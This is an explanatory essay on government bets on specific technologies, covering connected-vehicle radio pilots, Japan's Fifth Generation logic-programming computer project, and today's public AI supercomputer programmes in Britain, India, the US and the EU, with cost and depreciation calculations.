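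Some governments are still testing whether roadside equipment should assist automated vehicles. In 2020 Michigan announced a corridor of about 40 miles between Detroit and Ann Arbor for connected and automated vehicles, to be developed with the company Cavnue. It began with three miles of Interstate 94, where roadside sensors monitor the traffic. This is close to a design on the 1997 consortium's list, in which a car uses its own sensors but receives extra information from the road. The project has to show how much that information helps cars that can already drive without it, and the benefit will probably shrink as on-board sensors improve.

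### Which parts outlived the radio standard

When the FCC replaced DSRC with C-V2X, road agencies could keep much of what they had built. Utah's estimates, California's experience and the three federal pilots show fairly clearly which parts.

| Component | After the change of radio |
|---|---|
| Power supply, wiring, poles and mounts | Reusable |
| Fibre and other data links | Reusable, and useful for cameras and signals as well |
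| Traffic signal controllers | Still work, but engineers must connect the new radios to them |
| Message formats | The same messages, with new software to package and send them |
| Security certificates that prove a message is genuine | The same approach works with either radio |
| Staff skills, software code and test data | Mostly reusable |
| Roadside and on-board radios | Replaced, unless a unit contained both kinds |

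The equipment that remained useful generally had another use or did not depend on a particular way of sending the signal. Power and fibre at a junction can also serve a traffic camera, but a DSRC radio can only communicate with other DSRC radios. Agencies can test a proposed purchase by asking whether they would still want it if no car ever had a V2X radio. By that standard, a modern signal controller is usually a sound purchase, but fibre along a quiet rural road may not be.

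Keeping the hardware did not eliminate labour costs. New radios accounted for only 58% of Utah's estimate, and almost all the rest was for labour. An agency can reduce that part by ordering equipment with standard connections, so that a technician can swap the radio without rebuilding the cabinet. It can also train its own people. Tampa had local students install on-board units, and those skills carry over to the next device.

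The 1997 demonstration had a similar split. The magnets were useful only to cars with sensors to read them. Carnegie Mellon's lane-finding software went on sale soon after the demonstration, and the university's cars used radar at what was already the car industry's standard frequency. Drivers could benefit from the software or the radar on any road.

### What makes a pilot informative

A pilot is informative if its result would have been different had the design been a poor one. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 50% chance that drivers will eventually adopt a technology. It stages a demonstration that has a 95% chance of going well if they will adopt it, and a 90% chance if they won't, since skilled engineers can make most things work for a day. After a success, the chance of adoption is

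0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

The agency has learned almost nothing. Suppose it instead offers the equipment to ordinary buyers at the expected price, and sales reach a target in 80% of cases where the technology has a future and 20% of cases where it has none. Meeting the target raises the probability that the technology has a future to 80%, and missing it lowers that probability to 20%. This second trial may be less impressive to watch, but either result could change what the agency does next.

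The road pilots mostly tested things that were likely to work. By 2015 engineers knew that DSRC radios could exchange warnings, because 3,000 vehicles had done so in Ann Arbor. They did not know whether carmakers would fit the radios without a mandate, whether cities would maintain them once the grants ended, or whether the FCC would leave the spectrum alone. A pilot in which the government pays for the radios cannot show whether carmakers would fit them voluntarily, and no road pilot could show what the FCC would do.

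Engineers still learned from the pilots how to mount antennas on lorries, improve positioning and manage security certificates across thousands of devices, and later projects can use those methods with either radio. An independent assessment, which DOT summarised in *Manage Deployment Risks Related to Connected Vehicle Technology Maturity* (2022), recommended testing equipment earlier and reducing exposure to uncertainties outside the project. The first recommendation is easy to follow. For the second, the most useful step would have been to settle with the FCC, before buying equipment, which radio the sites could expect to keep.

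Timing also limited what the pilots could influence. The sites began operating between 2018 and 2021 and finished between 2020 and 2022, and DOT published the summary of results in May 2023. The FCC had made its decision about the band two and a half years earlier. Good safety evidence might also have influenced NHTSA's proposed mandate, but the agency withdrew the proposal six months after the summary appeared. As in 1997, the trials and the decisions followed different timetables.

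The trials would have been designed differently if DOT and the FCC had first agreed on how the results would be used. In 2015 they could have written down what the sites would have to show by 2019 for DSRC to keep its band, such as a given fall in red-light running or a number of new cars sold with radios. Regulators find it hard to make such a promise because circumstances change and other users want the spectrum. The promise also makes it clear when the sponsor has failed, and a department that has spent years promoting a technology may prefer a pilot that cannot fail. The 1997 consortium was deliberately put in that position.

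Some federal grants now select more strictly among projects. The 2021 infrastructure act provided $100 million a year for five years for SMART grants, which pay state and local governments to try new transport technology. A first grant of up to $2 million covers planning and a prototype, and only its recipients can compete for a second grant of up to $15 million. Unlike the three connected-vehicle sites, a SMART recipient can therefore complete a prototype that works as planned and still lose the second grant to a better project. But the $60 million vehicle-radio accelerator again requires each site to show mainly that its system performs safely and as designed.

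Competition between grant applicants still doesn't show whether anyone would pay for the result without a grant. A cheap way to find out is to return a few years after the money ends and check how many devices are still switched on and who is paying for them.

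## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, 1982 to 1992

When the FCC changed the vehicle radio, road agencies could keep most of their equipment other than the radios. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a project in which almost everything was specific to one design. Over eleven years MITI paid for processors, complete computers, an operating system and new programming languages, all for logic programming. The project is the clearest historical case of a government building hardware for a single AI paradigm.

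MITI had two motives besides the technology. It wanted to answer critics who accused Japan of copying American computers, and logic programming came mainly from outside the United States. According to *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009), MITI also hoped that building on logic programming would let Japanese companies leapfrog their American rivals.

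### Facts, rules and inference

Two lines of Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, show how facts and rules work together:

    parent(aiko, ben).  parent(ben, chie).
    grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).

In the first line, Aiko is a parent of Ben and Ben is a parent of Chie. The second is a rule: X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and that Y is a parent of Z. If a user asks for Aiko's grandchildren, the machine sets X to Aiko, finds a fact that makes Y Ben, then finds one that makes Z Chie. Each step is a logical inference, and the project measured the speed of its computers in logical inferences per second.

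A logic program does not fix the order of the work. If one contained a million facts about parents, a thousand processors could each search a thousandth of them, and the programmer would not have to organise the search. Robert Kowalski, one of the founders of logic programming, stressed this potential for parallel computing in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*.

The project's backers also thought that ordinary processors were badly suited to inference, which consists mostly of checking what type of data each word in memory holds and following references between words. Their engineers therefore added a tag to each word, a few extra bits showing whether it held a number, a symbol or an unknown, and gave the processor a special instruction for following references.

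### ICOT and its machines

MITI's planners held over a hundred meetings between 1979 and 1981. In 1982 the ministry and the computer industry founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes inference over stores of knowledge as the "kernel function" of future computing. Manufacturers lent the institute almost 200 researchers over the decade, usually for three or four years each.

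MITI spent about ¥8 billion on the project's first three years, ¥22 billion on the next four, ¥21 billion on the three after that and ¥3.6 billion on a final year that it added to the original ten, according to an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of ICOT's deputy directors, reproduced in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993). The total of about ¥54 billion matches the figure in the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converted the total to $417 million.

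MITI planned each stage only at the end of the one before, which let ICOT correct a serious problem with its language. ICOT had started with Prolog, which could not express several processes running at once. Kazunori Ueda, an ICOT researcher, designed a replacement that became the basis of a new language, KL1. When several rules could apply in KL1, the machine commits to the first whose preconditions hold and discards the rest. If a Prolog program is searching through Aiko's two children, it tries one and goes back to the other if the first leads nowhere. A KL1 programmer has to write that search explicitly.

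ICOT therefore gave up part of what had made logic programming attractive to run it on many processors. Chikayama (1994), in *Parallel Basic Software*, acknowledged that this had made KL1 lower-level than Prolog. ICOT's theorem prover partly made up for this loss and also proved a previously unproven result in algebra.

The stages were less useful for questioning the plan as a whole. *R&D History of the FGCS Project* explains that the plans and budget for each stage were to depend on what the previous stage had achieved. Reviewers judging progress this way can improve a machine without asking whether an ordinary workstation will soon do the same job. DOT's reviews of the three DSRC pilots had a similar gap.

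The planners wanted a prototype with about 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second. That was thousands of times faster than ICOT's first computer, a single-user workstation designed to make 20,000 to 30,000 inferences a second. *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* compares the five experimental parallel machines the institute had by 1992. The largest could hold 512 processors, two others 256 each, and the remaining two only 16 each.

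According to ICOT's figures in *What is PIM?*, the largest machine ran at about 250 million inferences a second, well inside the target range with half the planned processors. But this was its speed on a very simple program that joins two lists. The figure also appears to have been calculated by multiplying the speed of one processor, 300,000 to 600,000 inferences a second, by the 512 processors in the machine, which gives 154 to 307 million. Real programs would run more slowly, because processors have to wait for each other's results. David Kahaner, an American analyst in Tokyo, wrote in the *ONRASIA Scientific Information Bulletin* (1992, edited by Yamamoto and Barron) that it remained to be seen whether a real application could sustain 100 million.

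The public had heard of grander goals. Time's *The race is on to build fast, "intelligent" machines* listed a translating machine with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy among them. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed ICOT's research, said in 1992 that his team had dropped machine translation and much of its work on pattern recognition before the project started. Kahaner thought the impossible expectations came from the West, which is only partly fair. Time did publish its list two years after the launch, but Fuchi traced the exaggerated image to "dreams" his own side discussed at a conference in 1981.

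### The hardware bet and the paradigm bet

MITI had made two bets. The first was that logic programming would become the basis of AI, and perhaps of most computing. The second was that logic programs needed specially designed computers. Either bet could succeed while the other failed. If logic programming had taken over AI but ran just as well on ordinary computers, MITI would have backed the right idea and wasted its money on special processors. If hardly anyone wrote logic programs, even the best machine for running them would be of little use.

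ICOT's own engineers produced the strongest evidence against the project's bet on special hardware. After the main project ended, they wrote KLIC, which translates KL1 programs into C so that they can run on any computer with a C compiler. They then tested it on a single processor of the project's largest machine. The translated programs used few of the processor's special features, but on average they ran about as fast as the version that used them, a result Chikayama called "unexpected".

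The comparison was not quite even, because the specialised version carried some overhead for sharing work between processors that KLIC did not, and used twice as much memory for each reference. KLIC was also much slower when a process had to wait for data, though few programs did this often. Custom hardware probably helped more in the connections between processors. *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines* (Kumon and Hatazawa, 1994) found that KLIC's speed on tests that depended on communication was determined entirely by the general-purpose software that carried its messages.

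General-purpose chips were also getting faster. ICOT equated 250 million inferences a second with 3.6 billion instructions a second, or about 7 million for each of the machine's 512 processors. The American company DEC began selling its Alpha chip in 1992, and a single Alpha could execute more than 100 million instructions a second. By this crude measure, fewer than 40 Alphas would have matched the whole machine.

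Furukawa reported that the speed of one inference processor had quadrupled every three years, and makers of ordinary microprocessors nearly kept that pace through the 1990s. If ordinary chips quadruple in speed every three years, a special chip that starts out k times faster loses its lead after

t = 3 × log₄ k

years. A fourfold advantage lasts three years and a tenfold advantage five. The maker can win the lead back with a new design, but somebody has to pay for it. Chip companies spread that cost over a very large number of buyers, whereas ICOT and its partners had built only about 500 of their workstations and depended on MITI for each new generation. American makers of Lisp machines, special computers for the main AI language in the United States, lost their market to ordinary workstations in the same way in the late 1980s.

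Special hardware also made the paradigm harder to test. KL1 was the only high-level language on the parallel machines, so users could not run existing software, and the operating system was unfamiliar. Outsiders could hardly use ICOT's programs without ICOT's computers. Japanese companies had helped build the machines but did not turn them into products. Carl Hewitt, a long-standing critic of logic programming, wrote in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) that MITI's strategy backfired because the companies refused to do so. When Kahaner and other visitors asked industry officials how the project had affected their companies, the polite answer was "not much".

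The bet on logic programming took longer to settle. Much of its commercial hope rested on expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules, such as a specialist's rules for diagnosing a fault. Companies bought them eagerly in the early 1980s, but the rules were expensive to write and maintain, and by the early 1990s many suppliers had failed. Even so, the Stanford University News Service reported in 1994 that one Japanese company, Sekisui, was saving about $8 million a year with an expert system. The report came from Edward Feigenbaum, one of the technology's leading promoters, but it does suggest that expert systems found a modest place in industry. They did not become the foundation of computing, and companies could run them on ordinary machines.

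Neural networks then took AI in another direction. Researchers were already reviving them in the mid-1980s, while ICOT was at work, but the decisive result came in 2012, when a team in Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a network it had trained on two graphics cards. A tag that tells symbols from numbers does not speed up the arithmetic that a neural network needs, so even a perfectly executed inference machine would have been poorly suited to this kind of AI.

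Graphics cards, the forerunners of today's AI accelerators, were also specialised, but video game players had already paid for their development and would have kept paying if neural networks had failed.

### What the project left behind

In June 1992 ICOT invited overseas researchers to Tokyo to evaluate the project. According to ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992), the guests were people who had "cooperated and encouraged" the project, and Fuchi chaired the workshop. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who took part, called the event "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against MITI officials, with one member of the "Logic Programming Mafia" after another urging them to keep ICOT open.

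*Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) gave the most favourable verdict, calling the project "an outstanding success". Bibel thought ICOT had shown that one could design computers and software together on the basis of logic, and that parallel processing brought enormous gains. He had shared Fuchi's vision since 1979, so his approval is not surprising, and criticism from the same friendly group carries more weight. Shapiro reported that most speakers thought the hardware mattered less in the long run, and that some called spending so much on it a mistake. He judged that ICOT's applications had shown logic programming to be practical but not clearly superior, partly because ICOT's staff had written them, rather than people who needed them.

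In *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, Stevens (1992) wrote that ICOT had shown one could build a whole computing system on logic programming, but that special hardware gave it no performance advantage and people would not switch to it immediately. He added that a negative result in basic research is not a failure, and that only Japan had been willing to pay to find this out.

Whether the money was well spent depends partly on what MITI was trying to do. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that industrial competitiveness was never the goal and that MITI was funding basic research for the whole world. Yet *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), a history sympathetic to the project, says that MITI started it to boost Japan's computer industry. The planners' records suggest that it had both aims. If MITI had wanted only research results, it could have obtained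 many of them with software on ordinary computers, the approach on which Stevens thought future research should concentrate.

The strongest argument in ICOT's defence is what it did for people and software. A June 1992 New York Times article, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, described the project as "fizzling to a close" but credited it with training hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. Only about 200 had worked at ICOT itself, so the larger figure must include people at the companies. *Report on FGCS Project*, by another of the invited evaluators, predicted that Japanese manufacturers would draw heavily on these skills when they began designing parallel systems. Even Hewitt thought ICOT had been right to put so much effort into parallel computing, which is now standard in phones.

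MITI also released more than 70 large programs free of charge, with their source code and no restrictions on their use. At first most of them needed ICOT's machines, which limited the value of the release. KLIC removed that limit, and the software that no longer depended on ICOT's hardware survived best. By November 1994 engineers had moved KLIC to Unix workstations from seven manufacturers and to personal computers, and researchers outside the project had begun to build on it.

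### The American and British responses

The project alarmed other governments. The US Defense Department started its Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years, while American companies formed a research consortium in Texas. Britain ran the Alvey programme from 1984 to 1990. Both governments funded a wider range of approaches than Japan did. The Americans paid for chips, several kinds of parallel computer and various AI projects, and the British funded chip design, software engineering, expert systems and research on how people interact with computers, without building a national machine for any one language.

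The American programme never delivered the self-driving military vehicles it had promised, but its hedging left room for ideas outside the favoured paradigm. The Defense Department was the main funder of Carnegie Mellon's test van, which Dean Pomerleau taught to steer with a small neural network in 1989. In 1997, his team's cars drove themselves along the motorway near San Diego.

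## Public AI supercomputers

Unlike Japan's trade ministry in the 1980s, governments that build AI supercomputers today mostly buy chips that cloud companies already order by the hundred thousand. The main risk is that the chips will be outdated, because better ones will go on sale before the machine opens. A government has to decide in advance how many to buy, of what kind and on what terms.

### Four programmes

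Britain owns the two supercomputers that make up its AI Research Resource. The larger, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. It cost £225 million to build, and the government is paying another £75 million in running costs over five years, according to TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer*. The smaller, Dawn, is in Cambridge and has 1,024 Intel chips.

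Successful applicants get free computing time, measured in GPU-hours (one chip for one hour). Under the rules in the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, first-time users can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours and small companies up to 20,000. A competition for larger projects, which closed in January 2026, offered up to 150,000. Isambard-AI as a whole could supply 10,000 GPU-hours in under two hours and 150,000 in just over a day.

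The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports that about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 people used Isambard-AI in its first year, and that every call for applications drew more requests than the machine could meet. Olson's *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (2026) reports that it runs at more than 90% of capacity and that about a quarter of its time goes to companies.

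The government wants twenty times as much public AI computing by 2030. AMD, Dell and Cambridge have launched Zenith, an upgrade of Dawn. A national supercomputer in Edinburgh should enter service in the first quarter of 2028, according to EPCC (2026), the centre that will run it. A £750 million machine due in 2030 will combine established chips with new designs.

India rents AI computing capacity from private companies, which own the chips and offer them through a government portal. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion) over five years, nearly half of it for computing. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reports 14 such companies, with data centres in six cities. By March 2026 the pool held 38,231 GPUs, and the government had approved 190 projects, 78 of them for public bodies and 46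 for start-ups and small firms, according to New Kerala's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026).

Users pay about ₹65 (75 US cents) an hour. Before the subsidy, the average price was ₹115.85 an hour and high-end chips cost about ₹150, according to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*. If every chip in the pool ran all year at the average price, the government would pay about ₹1,700 crore ($200 million) a year, and the computing budget would last about three years. However, the government pays only for the hours people use.

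The United States has mainly connected computers that already exist. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024, with contributors including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but the NSF is now making it permanent, according to Government Executive (2026). It reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). In September 2026 the NSF gave two supercomputing centres in California and Texas $35 million over five years to run a shared portal and support users. The grant does not fund a large purchase of chips. In 2023 a federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years.

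The European Union has 19 AI factories, which offer start-ups and researchers free support and time on public supercomputers. On 30 July 2026 it invited consortia to bid for contracts to build as many as seven much larger gigafactories. DW (2026) reports a total of more than €30 billion, including €10 billion of public money. The EU and member states will not own these sites. They will buy time on them as an "anchor customer" under the terms in EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), and their promised payments make it easier for the builders to raise private money.

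According to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, each of four smaller sites can receive up to €100 million from the EU in a first phase and €400 million in a second. Each of three larger sites can receive up to €200 million and then €800 million. Member states match the EU's money, so at most €2 billion of the combined €10 billion is for the first phase. By the second phase, each site must have three or four times as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful AI factory. If that factory is the one built around the German supercomputer JUPITER, which has roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips, each site needs at least 72,000 to 96,000.

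Bidding for the larger sites closed on 3 December 2026. Some governments had not finished their budget procedures, so bidders for the smaller sites have until 4 February 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

| Programme | Chips | Who owns them | How users get time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Isambard-AI | 5,448 | The public | Free, by application |
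| India's compute portal | 38,231 | Private providers | Subsidised, about ₹65 an hour |
| US National AI Research Resource | No fixed number | Universities, agencies and companies | Free, by application |
| EU gigafactories | Three to four times today's largest AI factory, per site | Industry-led consortia | From the time that governments buy |

### How much demand is there?

The British figures show that people will use free computing, but they are weaker evidence of its value. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes an evaluation by the consultancy London Economics in which about two fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. People who received something valuable for free have little reason to rate it poorly. A companion study estimated a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending on AI computing.

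Another consultancy, Technopolis, estimated that Britain uses 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031, and that national programmes meet about 15% of today's demand. These estimates are hard to reconcile, because 15% of 33 billion is about 5 billion GPU-hours, while Isambard-AI and Dawn together could supply at most 57 million a year. Either the total is far too high or the 15% measures something else, such as the share of people surveyed, so the forecast is a poor basis for deciding how large a supercomputer to build.

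In Europe, it is unclear who will pay for the rest of the capacity. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), a German foundation, argued that the Commission had treated a shortage of computing as the main obstacle to European AI and neglected demand. Mistral, the French company most likely to need a gigafactory for training, has raised money for its own site near Paris. The Commission received 77 proposals in an earlier informal round, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, but these came from places that wanted to host a gigafactory and receive subsidies, so they don't show how many customers would rent time on one.

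### Neural networks, one supplier and one site

All four governments assume that AI will continue to consist mainly of large neural networks, and nothing in 2025 or 2026 counts strongly against that. However, the design of these networks did change in ways that affect hardware. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them to produce each token (a word or part of one). Such a model needs a lot of memory for a modest amount of arithmetic, so a chip chosen for its arithmetic alone suits it poorly.

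If neural networks stopped being the dominant approach to AI, Isambard-AI would remain more useful than Japan's inference machines did, because its chips also run scientific simulations. That advantage is shrinking because chipmakers' largest recent gains have been in low-precision arithmetic, which is accurate enough for neural networks but not for many simulations.

Three of the four programmes also depend heavily on Nvidia. According to Techzine's *EU's €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*, 18 members of the European Parliament warned the Commission about relying on a single chip supplier. There are alternatives, such as TPUs, the accelerators that Google designs and uses to train its Gemini models. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of them. India's pool includes 1,050 TPUs as well as AMD and Amazon chips, and the EU has signed letters of intent with AMD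 and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia.

Buying from a second supplier also carries risk. Britain bought Intel chips for Dawn, but Intel began winding down that line in 2024, before the Research Resource had opened, and the upgrade uses AMD chips. Researchers who had tuned their programs for Intel have to adapt them again. Common tools such as PyTorch handle most of the differences between chips, so the move is easier for ordinary projects than for those heavily optimised for particular hardware.

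The case for a central cluster comes from how engineers train a model. They spread the examples over thousands of chips, and after each step all the chips exchange their corrections to the weights, so a slow connection between any of them delays the rest. Companies have nevertheless begun to train across several sites. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked new data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they could work on one model. Researchers at Google DeepMind have also shown that each group of chips can work alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging corrections with the others, which greatly reduces the traffic between groups. These developments make a single giant site less necessary, but they don't make small sites equivalent to one. Microsoft's sites are enormous, and developers outside the largest companies have so far used such methods only for models well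 below the frontier.

### Training against running models

Running a finished model, called inference, makes different demands on hardware. To produce a token, a chip has to read every weight the model uses from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion one-byte weights. A chip that reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, about as fast as those in Isambard-AI, can read them all about 57 times a second, so one user gets at most about 57 tokens a second however fast the chip does arithmetic. Providers make the service cheap by serving many users on each pass through the weights. Very little of this work needs thousands of linked chips.

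Commercial use is shifting toward running models. Deloitte predicted in late 2025 that this would take about two thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from half the year before. But the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, a leading developer, spent most of its 2024 computing budget on research, experiments and training. Both can be right, because a company developing models uses computing differently from the much larger number of companies using them.

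In *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), cloud consultant Abhijeet Kate estimates that training takes around 80% of the GPU-hours in India's programme, but that more than 60% of the start-ups requesting access want to run models. A few long training jobs account for most of the hours. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, complains in the same piece that many of the chips suit running models better than training large ones.

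The distinction is also becoming less sharp. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt problems many thousands of times and rewarding the good answers, and most of the computing this requires is running the model. In May 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect used this method to further train a 32-billion-weight model on machines scattered around the world, which was possible because the machines could generate answers separately.

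A training cluster would still be useful if demand shifted towards running models. Isambard-AI can run models, and Bristol is preparing to offer that as a service. But many users would not need the fast links between chips that the public had paid for. A cluster built only for running models would be a worse choice for a research programme, since it could not do the training jobs.

### A cluster after three and five years

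Isambard-AI has a published price, which makes it possible to estimate how quickly such a purchase loses value. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* puts the annual decline in hardware costs at 30%. Epoch AI, whose data Stanford used, describes the trend as a 30% annual rise in performance per dollar, which is slower, since 30% more work for the same money lowers the cost of a unit of work by only 23%. With t for the number of years since the purchase, the price of the same computing power bought new, in millions of pounds, is

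225 / 1.3^t on the slower reading, and 225 × 0.7^t on the faster one.

| | At purchase | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per pound rises 30% a year | £225 million | £102 million | £61 million |
| Cost falls 30% a year | £225 million | £77 million | £38 million |

At these rates, the government could buy an equivalent machine after five years for between a sixth and just over a quarter of what it paid. The government announced the £225 million in November 2023, 20 months before the launch. At the slower rate, the same computing would already have cost about a third less by the launch.

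The calculation treats the whole price as spent on chips, but some of it paid for a building and cooling, which don't get cheaper at that rate and will probably outlast the chips. The published rates also measure peak arithmetic. Memory speed has improved more slowly, so a cluster used to run models becomes outdated more slowly.

The Cambridge upgrade allows a rough check on the published rates at which the price of computing performance has fallen. The UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* puts its price at £36 million. If the sixfold gain is right, that bought as much performance as about 6,100 of Dawn's chips. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips and cost more than six times as much as the upgrade, though its chips are faster than Dawn's and its price includes the site. Makers also tend to quote performance on the kind of arithmetic on which a new chip does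 best. Even with generous allowances for these differences, the price seems to have fallen at least as fast as the published rates.

A machine that has lost most of its value can still be worth running. Isambard-AI costs about £15 million a year to run. On the slower estimate, an equivalent replacement in year five would cost £61 million, or about £12 million a year over five years, excluding electricity and staff. Replacement would save money only if the new machine cost less than £3 million a year to run. On the faster estimate, the limit is about £7 million, which a much more efficient machine might meet.

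A supercomputer's prestige fades sooner. Salmon notes that between November 2025 and November 2026 Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking of supercomputers and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. Neither machine had become slower, but others had bought newer ones.

### Three years or six

The useful life of accelerators became a subject of public debate in November 2025, when the investor Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of overstating their profits. A company that spreads the cost of a chip over six years reports a smaller expense each year than one that spreads it over three. Burry argued that the accounts should reflect Nvidia's release of a new generation every two or three years. He estimated that the companies would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

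Nvidia replied that its customers assume a life of four to six years because that is how long the chips last in practice, and that buyers were still using its 2020 model heavily. Amazon had shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta had lengthened its own to five and a half.

Wear is the smaller part of the problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days, or roughly nine times a year for every 100 chips. Many of the affected chips can be used again after a restart or repair, so the rate of permanent loss must be lower. Most accelerators retired after four years will probably still work.

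Competition for electricity and space shortens the chips' life. If a data centre can't get more power, an old chip takes up power that a new one would use to do several times the work. A company with paying customers waiting has good reason to replace it early, but a university with a fixed grant and a queue of students may sensibly keep it for seven years.

How long a supercomputer lasts matters to public buyers because it affects what they pay per GPU-hour. At 90% use, Isambard-AI supplies about 43 million GPU-hours a year. Including construction and running costs, each GPU-hour costs £2.10 if the machine lasts three years, £1.40 if it lasts five and £1.22 if it lasts six.

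### Owning, renting, vouchers and stages

The Indian minister who announced the subsidised prices put the world market rate at $2.50 to $3 an hour, with a midpoint of about £2.06. At that midpoint, renting the hours that Isambard-AI supplies in five years would cost about £443 million, against £300 million to own the machine. If a new design made the machine worthless after two years, the owner would have spent £255 million, while a renter would have spent £177 million and could stop renting.

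Owning therefore saves £143 million if the design lasts and loses £78 million if it doesn't. The two break even when the chance of such a change is

143 / (143 + 78) ≈ 65%

A government that thinks a sudden change is less likely than that should own its supercomputer, if the rent is really £2.06 an hour. But India's providers bid to supply high-end chips for about ₹150 (£1.30) an hour. At that price, five years of renting would cost £280 million, which is cheaper than owning even if nothing changed. The result depends more on the rent a government can negotiate than on its view of the future of AI. Rents usually fall as chips improve, which favours renting, but an owner can reuse the building for the next machine and should get some money for the old accelerators.

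With a voucher, unlike a public rental contract, the user chooses where to spend the money. India's subsidy works somewhat like a voucher, since approved users pick from the providers on a portal and the government covers 40% to 60% of the cost, by Kate's estimate. Users can switch to a new kind of chip as soon as a provider offers it, and the provider with the old chips bears the loss. Providers will want compensation for that risk, through a higher price or a minimum volume.

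Buying in stages limits the loss to what the government has spent so far. Most of the EU's money comes in the second phase, though consortia can buy hardware in either phase. Staging protects the public only if somebody is willing to refuse the second payment, and DOT's reviews of its vehicle-radio pilots could not stop a well-run project that few people needed. The published requirement for the EU's second phase is a number of chips. A requirement that customers had used a stated share of the first chips would show whether more were worth buying.

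| Arrangement | What the public loses if the design changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Owning (Isambard-AI) | The rest of the machine's useful life, less resale | Replacement is slow |
| Buying time in advance (EU gigafactories) | Hours it has promised to buy and no longer wants | Pays even if few people use them |
| Hourly subsidy or voucher (India) | Almost nothing | Supply and price can change suddenly |
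| Pooling others' machines (US) | Almost nothing | Contributors can withdraw |
| Buying in stages (EU, Britain) | The stages already paid for | Sponsors rarely cancel the next stage |

Britain is also committing to new designs in stages. Its £750 million machine includes £400 million for chips, including a £150 million advance commitment to buy novel ones from start-ups and British firms, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* (2026). The University of Bristol describes it as a commitment for chips that run models. Under an advance commitment, the buyer specifies what it needs and pays when a product meets the specification, so the developer carries the technical risk. The government still has to write the specification several years in advance. A core of established chips will limit the damage if the new ones perform poorly.

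### Assured access, skills and independence

Public buyers have good reasons to consider more than price. Users in India complain that they lack the predictable, long-term access that ownership would provide. Kate told Singh that a seven-day limit on leases creates "real operational risk" for companies adapting a model, and that founders would rather have predictable access than cheaper access. Under that limit, a project the size of Britain's largest regular allotment would have to run almost 900 chips continuously to finish in one lease. Subbarao wants multi-year commitments for those who train large models.

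A government could write longer leases into a rental contract, but it would lose some flexibility. Ownership also doesn't guarantee reliability. One of Subbarao's complaints is about breakdowns at AIRAWAT, a supercomputer owned by India's public sector.

Charging for computer time would be a simpler way to ration it than having a committee allocate it, but Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, told Olson that some socially valuable projects would then lose out. In a May 2026 survey, 87% of Isambard-AI's users said they could not have done their work without free access. This is a good argument for free access, but a government can also offer that on rented chips.

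Skills are harder to rent. Bristol had no data centre or operating team when it began work in late 2023, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. It chose open-source software so that it could change hardware later without rebuilding everything, and other organisations now use some of the programs it wrote. If Nvidia's chips fell out of favour, the team and most of the software would remain, much as fibre and signal controllers outlasted DSRC. A government that rents also needs some people with these skills, to judge whether a provider's chips deliver what the contract promises.

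The argument about independence became more concrete in June 2026, when the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's advanced models. British companies that had started building on one of them lost access overnight. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* concludes that whoever rents AI from abroad leaves someone else holding "the off switch".

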